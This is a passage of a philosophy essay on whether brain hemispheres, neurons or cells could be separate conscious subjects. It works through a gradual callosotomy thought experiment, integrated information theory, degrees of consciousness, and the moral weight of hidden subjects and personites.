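Suppose surgeons could cut the woman's callosum one fibre at a time, from front to back. She looks at a point between a red book on her left and a green tree on her right. At first she sees both together and can easily compare their colours. After the last cut, she says she sees a tree, but her left hand points to a picture of a book. B.T.'s case suggests that if her brain had years to adapt, she might do as well as ever until only a centimetre or so was left. Losing any one of the roughly 200 million fibres would make almost no difference.

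If a new subject appears during the operation, supporters of natural wholes must say that it appears at a threshold, because on their view a holon either has an interior of its own or doesn't. They have no rule for locating that threshold. But they may not expect a new subject at all, since the woman is still one living animal, and a hemisphere fails Smith's tests because it can neither reproduce nor live outside a body. They would then predict that she remains one subject while what she sees gradually becomes less unified.

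James's objection rules out describing the woman's experience at the start as the sum of two smaller subjects' experiences, but it doesn't determine what happens next. Since James thought that a person's consciousness corresponds to the activity of her whole brain, he could expect one stream to be replaced by two new ones. Edwards and Sevush, who locate experience in single neurons, would expect the number of subjects to stay the same, with some cells only receiving fewer signals.

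Defenders of combination expect gradual change. Roelofs can say that each hemisphere was a subject before the first cut, though nobody noticed because its experiences were so closely joined with the other's. Both hemispheres would still be subjects after the last cut, and so would the whole brain, which would still share the experiences of its parts. The unity between the experiences of red and green would fade, and we should expect to find partial unity between the first cut and the last.

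IIT predicts a sharp change, as in Mørch's example of hemispheres whose connections heal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system spanning both hemispheres starts with a φs of 0.50, while the best system within the left hemisphere has 0.45 and the best within the right has 0.30. Cutting fibres lowers the φs of the spanning system. When it falls below 0.45, the left-hand system becomes a subject. The right-hand system becomes one at the same moment, because no overlapping system now excludes it. In the 2004 version of IIT, a much weaker complex could still span both hemispheres and a structure beneath them, but this is not allowed under the current exclusion rule.

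An investigator could stop the operation after every million fibres and test how well the woman compares the colours. IIT's supporters might welcome a sudden collapse in her scores, but a gradual loss of unity could also cause one, just as speech on a telephone line that slowly gets noisier can suddenly become impossible to follow. If her scores fell slowly, IIT could still be true, because the theory doesn't require her behaviour to change when one subject replaces another.

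Her reports wouldn't help much either. Her speech depends on her left hemisphere throughout, so she would keep saying she was one person. If the right hemisphere were a subject, it would have to answer with the left hand, but that hand would point to the book whether or not there was any experience behind the movement. Even if the right hemisphere could answer questions after the last cut, its memories couldn't show whether it had been a separate subject before the first, because any memory of that time would be of seeing the book and the tree together.

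Reconnecting the hemispheres wouldn't settle the question. If the woman then remembered seeing a book without a tree and also a tree without a book, those memories could have come from two subjects and merged, or from a single subject who had switched from one hemisphere to the other.

Temporarily anaesthetising one hemisphere, as doctors sometimes do before surgery, is also inconclusive. Colombo and colleagues count such tests as part of the evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness, but this is consistent with both IIT and the combination view. The two views differ on whether a hemisphere is already a subject while the other is awake and connected to it.

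Experiments can still decide some narrower disputes. Recordings of eye movements, muscle activity and reaction times could show how much split-brain patients rely on cross-cueing. If both hemispheres performed a task at the same instant, and there was independent reason to think the task required consciousness, that would count against Bayne's proposal that a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres. Measurements of the isolated cortex after hemispherotomy could give better evidence of whether it is awake. But these tests can't show whether a hemisphere was a hidden subject before the operation or became one during it. Even if someone could calculate φs for the woman's brain and identify the fibre at which, according to IIT, one subject becomes two, her spoken and manual responses would be the same just before that fibre was cut and just after.

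## What a subject of low quality would be, and what it would be owed

Colombo and colleagues concluded that surgically isolated cortex probably has reduced awareness or none. There is something it is like to be in that state only if some awareness remains. People who attribute experience to cells, atoms or circuits usually call it faint or simple, but these words can mean several things.

### What "faint" could mean

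A subject's experience could be slight in at least five ways.

- *Less content*: it might experience only an unbroken redness, like Coleman's imaginary Red, without shapes, sounds or thoughts.
- *Less intensity*: it might feel a twinge where another subject would feel a stabbing pain.
- *Less unity*: it might have many experiences but few of them together, as Roelofs suggests for the air in a room.
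- *Shorter duration*: it might exist for a tenth of a second.
- *No pleasure or suffering*: it might see colours without liking or minding anything. Philosophers call experiences that feel good or bad *valenced*.

The intensity of an experience and the amount of content in it can vary independently. A terrible toothache can drive almost everything else out of a person's mind, so that her experience is intense but has little content. A neuron with a very simple experience might therefore, for all anyone knows, be in agony. Wilber's "depth" doesn't help us judge intensity, because it measures only how many layers a thing has.

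A low *probability* of experience is different again. A doctor who sees a one in a hundred chance that a patient under anaesthetic is in agony doesn't mean that the patient feels a hundredth as much pain. The phrase "perhaps slightly conscious" conflates probability with degree, and the two can call for different responses. More evidence might remove the doctor's doubt without changing how much pain the patient feels.

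### Whether consciousness comes in degrees

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that conscious states differ along several dimensions, so we can't rank people by how conscious they are as we can by height. They were criticising the way doctors often speak of levels of consciousness, as if there were a single scale from coma to an alert adult. A dreamer may see a detailed scene but be unable to reason about it, while a sedated patient may notice much less but follow a simple instruction. We would have to decide how to weigh detail against control before we could say which of them is more conscious.

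They also doubted that consciousness comes in degrees. According to Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), Hohwy said that a person is always either conscious or not, and that what varies is how much she is conscious of and what she does with it. For a patient with a severe brain injury, it may be more useful to ask whether she can hear her family's voices or only meaningless noise.

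*The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains Blog, defends the all-or-nothing view with the example of someone going under an anaesthetic. She may be barely awake, but there is definitely something it is like to be in that state. Likewise, someone who can only just make out a shape in the mist definitely has an experience of the mist.

This shows that the slightest experience is enough to make something a subject, but it leaves open whether one subject can be more conscious than another. An object either has mass or has none, but a brick has more mass than a feather. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee uses the common idea that a conscious being has the "lights on inside" to distinguish two meanings of "consciousness". It can mean the light, which makes a being feel some way at all, or the lit room, which is what it feels like to be that being. The light could be simply on or off even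 if some rooms contained far more than others.

In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. Lee had argued earlier, in *Degrees of Consciousness*, that the answer depends on the correct theory of consciousness, but that most theories imply degrees. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen disagree with Lee less than it seems. They accept that people can be conscious of more or less, and Lee doesn't need every such difference to fit on one scale.

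It is less clear whether a thing must always be either conscious or not. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* treats it as a real possibility that something might be seven-eighths of a subject, or that there might be no fact about whether it is one subject or seventeen. It argues that if consciousness depends on complicated natural processes, we shouldn't expect those processes always to produce a whole number of subjects. Vertebrates may be easy to count only because of how their bodies happen to be built. Reducing Suffering's *Consciousness is a process not a moment* also questions the feeling that consciousness has a clear cut-off.

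Our inability to imagine a borderline case of being a subject is weak evidence that there are none, because any experience we imagine will be a definite one. If there are borderline cases, there might be no answer to whether a neuron is a subject, even given a complete description of it. This is different from the neuron having a faint experience, which would make it a subject, and from our not knowing whether it has an experience, since there would then still be an answer.

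### The idle grid

IIT seems to offer a single scale in Φ, its measure of the amount of consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that the theory gives enormous values of Φ to very simple networks, such as a flat grid of logic gates, each linked to its nearest neighbours. Even if all the gates are inactive, Φ grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, so a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any human. Aaronson considered this absurd. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious, and compared its experience to that of someone staring at a blank wall.

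Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ doesn't have to mean a rich consciousness. IIT identifies an experience with a structure, and they propose measuring at least three things: average Φ over time, how much this structure changes, and how complex it is. The idle grid would score very high on average Φ, zero on change and close to zero on complexity. IIT links grid-like connections to the experience of space, so they think the grid would experience an empty expanse and no passage of time.

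This is a good answer to the charge that IIT gives the grid a richer mental life than ours, though the grid would still be a subject. A drawback of the reply is that Albantakis and colleagues presented Φ as the quantity of consciousness, whereas Barrett and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what aspect of experience Φ captures.

Lack of change is also a poor guide to how much an experience matters. A pain that stayed the same for a week would be worse than one that came and went. If the grid's experience is harmless, that is because experiencing empty space doesn't hurt, not because the experience never changes. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering. If they are right, we couldn't tell from a subject's Φ whether it was suffering.

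Even the length of the grid's experience is unclear. Barrett and colleagues say the grid would have an experience when somebody assembled it and no *further* ones while it stayed idle. That could mean a brief experience followed by none, or one experience that lasts for years.

### Looking for small subjects in the brain and in cells

The neurobiologist Semir Zeki thinks the visual system contains many "micro-consciousnesses". Area V4 is important for colour and area V5 for motion, and damage to one can leave the other's function intact. In 1997 Zeki and Konstantinos Moutoussis showed people squares that moved up and down while switching between red and green. People matched the colours with the directions as if they became aware of a colour about 80 milliseconds before a movement. Zeki inferred that the two areas produce separate experiences at slightly different times, and that the brain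 joins them later.

Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston argued instead that the result arises because people match the most noticeable events in each sequence, and a change of colour is easier to place in time than a reversal of direction. If so, the delay doesn't necessarily show when an experience occurs.

Zeki also studied a man known as G.Y., who had lost most of the primary visual cortex on one side but could still report fast movement in the affected part of his visual field. This suggests that V5 can contribute an experience without its usual input. But it was G.Y. who reported the movement, so his case supports the view that a small area can supply some of a person's experience, and gives little reason to think the area is itself a subject. A micro-consciousness could simply be one of the woman's experiences, like her experience of the red book.

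Other scientists look for small subjects outside the brain. The psychologist Arthur Reber argued in *The First Minds* (2019) that all living cells are sentient, and has defended the claim with the plant biologist František Baluška. They point out that single cells sense their surroundings, store information and adjust their behaviour. A gut bacterium, for example, swims for longer in one direction when a nutrient's concentration is rising. Chemical changes to its receptors allow it to compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier.

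Biologists understand this mechanism fairly well and can explain it without mentioning experience. That makes the behaviour poor evidence that the bacterium feels anything, though it doesn't prove the absence of feeling, since biologists might one day explain the woman's brain in the same way. Researchers who study pain in animals often look for trade-offs, such as a hermit crab accepting a stronger electric shock to keep a better shell. But bacteria also respond to the balance between an attractive chemical and a repellent one, so a trade-off alone can't be a sufficient test.

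Reber and Baluška also appeal to anaesthetics, which can stop a Venus flytrap from closing. Andreas Draguhn, Jon Mallatt and David Robinson replied in 2021 that anaesthetics affect membranes and ion channels in many kinds of cell. So if a plant stops responding under anaesthetic, that doesn't show it was conscious before.

Findings about human brains can't easily fill the gap. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a Rethink Priorities study by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, distinguishes a correlate of consciousness from an explanation of it. Suppose researchers find that signals loop back through the cortex whenever people report seeing something. Electrons also influence one another in loops, but that is no reason to think that they see. The researchers' finding covers only beings who can report their experiences. Extending it to neurons or electrons would require a theory of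 *why* the loops matter, and that theory would be much more speculative than the finding.

### Hidden experience and what it adds up to

Luke Muehlhauser raised the possibility of hidden experience in a 2017 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. After carbon monoxide poisoning, a patient known as D.F. couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, but she could turn a card to the right angle and post it through. Most researchers conclude that unconscious processes guided her hand, but some part of her brain may have consciously seen the slot and had no way to report it.

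If such subjects exist, there might be a great many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a thousand parts of the woman has a 1% chance of being a subject, and that each would count for 1% as much as she does. Each part then adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 of a person, to the expected total, and the thousand together add 0.1 of a person. A million such parts would add 100 people, so most of the expected moral weight would belong to her parts rather than to her.

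The figure of 100 can describe two different situations. If the chances are independent, about 10,000 of the million parts will be subjects, and the total will almost certainly be close to 100. If the parts are so alike that either all are subjects or none is, there is a 99% chance that they add nothing and a 1% chance that they add 10,000 people. The second situation seems more realistic for neurons, because our doubts concern neurons in general. Someone who simply maximises expected value will treat the two alike, but many people would hesitate to give up much for the 1% chance in the second.

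Fischer and his colleagues examine the same reasoning with real neuron counts. As they set it out, the argument's premises are that some groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated in isolation, and that being part of a larger conscious system doesn't stop them from being conscious. In *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, the philosopher James Blackmon (2016) similarly argues that if minds depend only on the intrinsic properties of brains, typical brains host many minds.

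A chicken's brain has about 220 million neurons, so a human brain, with its 86 billion, could hold roughly 400 groups of that many neurons. If each of the two premises has a 20% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, there is a 4% chance of 400 subjects. Fischer and colleagues assume there is just one subject in the other 96% of cases. The expected number is 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

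Some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, so the groups could be much smaller. A human brain could hold 8.6 million groups of 10,000 neurons. If both premises have a 20% chance of being true, and there is the same chance that groups of this size are big enough to be conscious, the expected number of subjects is about 68,801 in a human brain and about 177 in a chicken's. Even if all three chances are 5%, the expected number in a human brain is about 1,076.

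Fischer and colleagues argue that these numbers probably aren't a reason to spend money on people instead of chickens, at least for someone who values equal welfare equally, whoever has it. They cite estimates that campaigns for better treatment of farmed chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if a chicken's welfare counts as much as a person's. They don't endorse all of these estimates, but even if 5,000 were ten times too high, the factor would be 500, which is still more than 400.

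Theories on which small groups of neurons are conscious tend to imply that small animals are conscious too. The average human body carries perhaps two million mites, which together have about 1% as many neurons as a human brain, and there are some 20 quadrillion ants on Earth. Someone who took hidden subjects seriously might therefore end up prioritizing ants and mites over people.

The sums also depend on the premise that small groups of neurons would be conscious in isolation, which Fischer and colleagues consider very improbable. A fruit fly's brain evolved to run a whole animal, connecting senses, internal states and behaviour in ways that keep the fly alive. An equally large clump of human neurons evolved to do a small part of a much larger job, so there is no reason to expect it to be organised like a fly's brain. This is a strong reply to anyone who infers consciousness from the number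 of neurons, but it is weaker against IIT or panpsychism, which don't require a conscious system to run an animal. It is also weaker for a whole hemisphere, which can run a body if the other hemisphere is gone.

### Counting an experience once

Some of these totals may count the same experience twice. Roelofs would say that the woman and a nearly complete copy of her brain share a headache. If so, a doctor who cures it relieves only one pain, and we should count it once.

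This answer works well for near-copies but not for hidden subjects, whose experiences we are assuming the woman can't report. Even if she shares a hidden pain in Roelofs's minimal sense, it should count once, in addition to the pains she knows about. Brian Tomasik argues in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* that adding up welfare becomes difficult when minds have no clear edges and contain one another. Counting experiences instead of subjects removes some of the difficulty, but someone still has to decide when activity in two places amounts to one pain.

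Sharing also doesn't settle questions of fairness between subjects. Mark Johnston illustrates this with *personites*, which are parts of a person's life that are themselves much like people. If the woman has parts in time as well as in space, one of them is her whole life except the last hour. *Perdurantism, Fecklessness + the Veil* describes personites as beginning and ending at every moment of her life. A personite's experience can match hers in content, intensity and unity, and differ only in being shorter. People who die an hour earlier than others don't matter less, so it is hard to see why a personite should matter less.

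Suppose the woman spends this winter learning Hungarian for a trip next summer. A personite that ends in spring does the work and never goes on the trip. Similarly, if a court punishes her for a crime she committed ten years ago, it also punishes personites that began last year and did nothing wrong. In both cases, she and the personite may have exactly the same tedious or painful experience. Counting that experience once keeps the total right, but the personite still gets a worse deal than she does.

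Johnston concludes that personites don't exist. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* suggests that they could exist but have no moral status of their own. It also points out that we judge it permissible for Mark to make his personite "Shorty" learn Hungarian, though it would be wrong for a neighbour to sign Mark up for classes without his consent. If personites lack moral status, we need some explanation of why a person has it, since the two may be alike throughout the time they share. *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022) argues that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites have the same moral status as persons.

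### Parts that want something else

If the parts' interests always agreed with the woman's, anything good for her would be good for them, so hidden subjects would rarely affect what she should do. They might still affect how much her welfare counted compared with a chicken's, which is why Fischer and colleagues are careful to say that they only assume such agreement. A group of neurons could have feelings unconnected to what she reports. If we couldn't tell whether an action would help or harm it, the possible benefits and harms might cancel out in our estimates.

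The agreement may also fail in a more disturbing way. In *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, Coleman (2025) presents a letter from his own visual cortex, signed Vincent. Vincent complains that he processes images day and night, never chooses what to look at, and can't act on anything he sees. He has several billion neurons, compared with about 300 million in a cat's brain, and he wonders why the cat should have a body and a life while he has neither. He objects to existing only to serve somebody else, though he doesn't claim to be in much pain.

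*What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (2022), by the philosopher Dustin Crummett, calls beings of this kind "non-agential subjects", meaning that they have experiences that matter morally but are not responsible for some or all of what the organism does voluntarily. Coleman also quotes Evan Williams, who worried that if the right hemisphere is a separate subject, America might contain 300 million slaves.

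Coleman gives Vincent his human vocabulary and his resentment, and a real visual cortex may have neither. A subject that had never acted, and had no idea of acting, might not mind being unable to. Vincent would answer that confinement can be bad for someone who doesn't know what she is missing. That seems right about a child raised in a locked room, because the room keeps her from using abilities she has. It is less clear that a visual cortex has any such abilities, since it developed as part of a larger brain and has only ever worked as part of one.

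### Subjects that cannot fare well or badly

A subject that sees red but neither enjoys nor minds it may have nothing at stake. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes a *welfare subject* as a being whose life can go better or worse for it. If small subjects aren't welfare subjects, then on a view on which our only duty is to promote welfare, a million of them add nothing to the invented total.

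Roelofs similarly thinks that consciousness matters morally when it motivates. On this view, a being without preferences, however rich its experience, would deserve no more care than a fine painting. Vincent finds this monstrous, because it would allow someone to save one insect that has preferences by letting a tram run over five humans who have none. People who share his reaction may think we owe some beings respect regardless of their welfare, and Mogensen discusses whether a being could have moral standing without having welfare. But respect usually means not overriding someone's choices or using her without her consent, which is hard to apply to an atom because atoms make no choices.

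Even someone convinced that neurons have experiences needs a further reason to think that those experiences feel good or bad. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that neurons have experiences at all. Fischer and colleagues suggest that some kinds of suffering, such as the pain of rejection, depend on complex representations of which a brain is unlikely to contain thousands of copies.

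### When a result counts against its premises

A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms. Suppose each atom has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being a subject, and that its welfare would then count for a billionth of a person's. In expectation, the gram's welfare would still count for as much as about 20 people's, and the figure for a gram of sand would be similar.

Unwelcome ethical consequences alone are not a reason to reject panpsychism or to deny that personites exist. But this result does show that something is wrong with using the numbers in this way. Nobody has a reason to choose one in a trillion over one in a trillion trillion, and the smaller figure would reduce the total from 20 people to almost nothing. Nobody knows what would be good for a silicon atom either, so we can't use the total to decide how to treat the computer.

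The case for counting the woman's million parts is not much stronger. If the two figures of 1% are both a hundred times too high, the parts add 0.01 of a person instead of 100 people. Fischer and colleagues call such probabilities fragile, because a new argument could easily change them. They add that someone could invent the opposite theory, on which small brains feel things *more* intensely because they have fewer ways of coping. They recommend further research and advise against acting on the idea of hidden subjects for now, or at least against committing more than a small share of resources to it.

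The cortex that surgeons isolate in a hemispherotomy is a more serious case, because it doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance by a huge number. It is a single candidate, made of the tissue that supports experience in everyone else, and doctors could test how it responds to stimulation. If they found that it was awake, they would have to ask whether keeping it alive was good for it. Coleman quotes a related argument by Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu about patients whom doctors had wrongly believed to be unconscious. They argue that discovering such a patient is conscious may not be a strong reason to keep her alive, if she is aware of being cut off from nearly everything that makes a life worth living.
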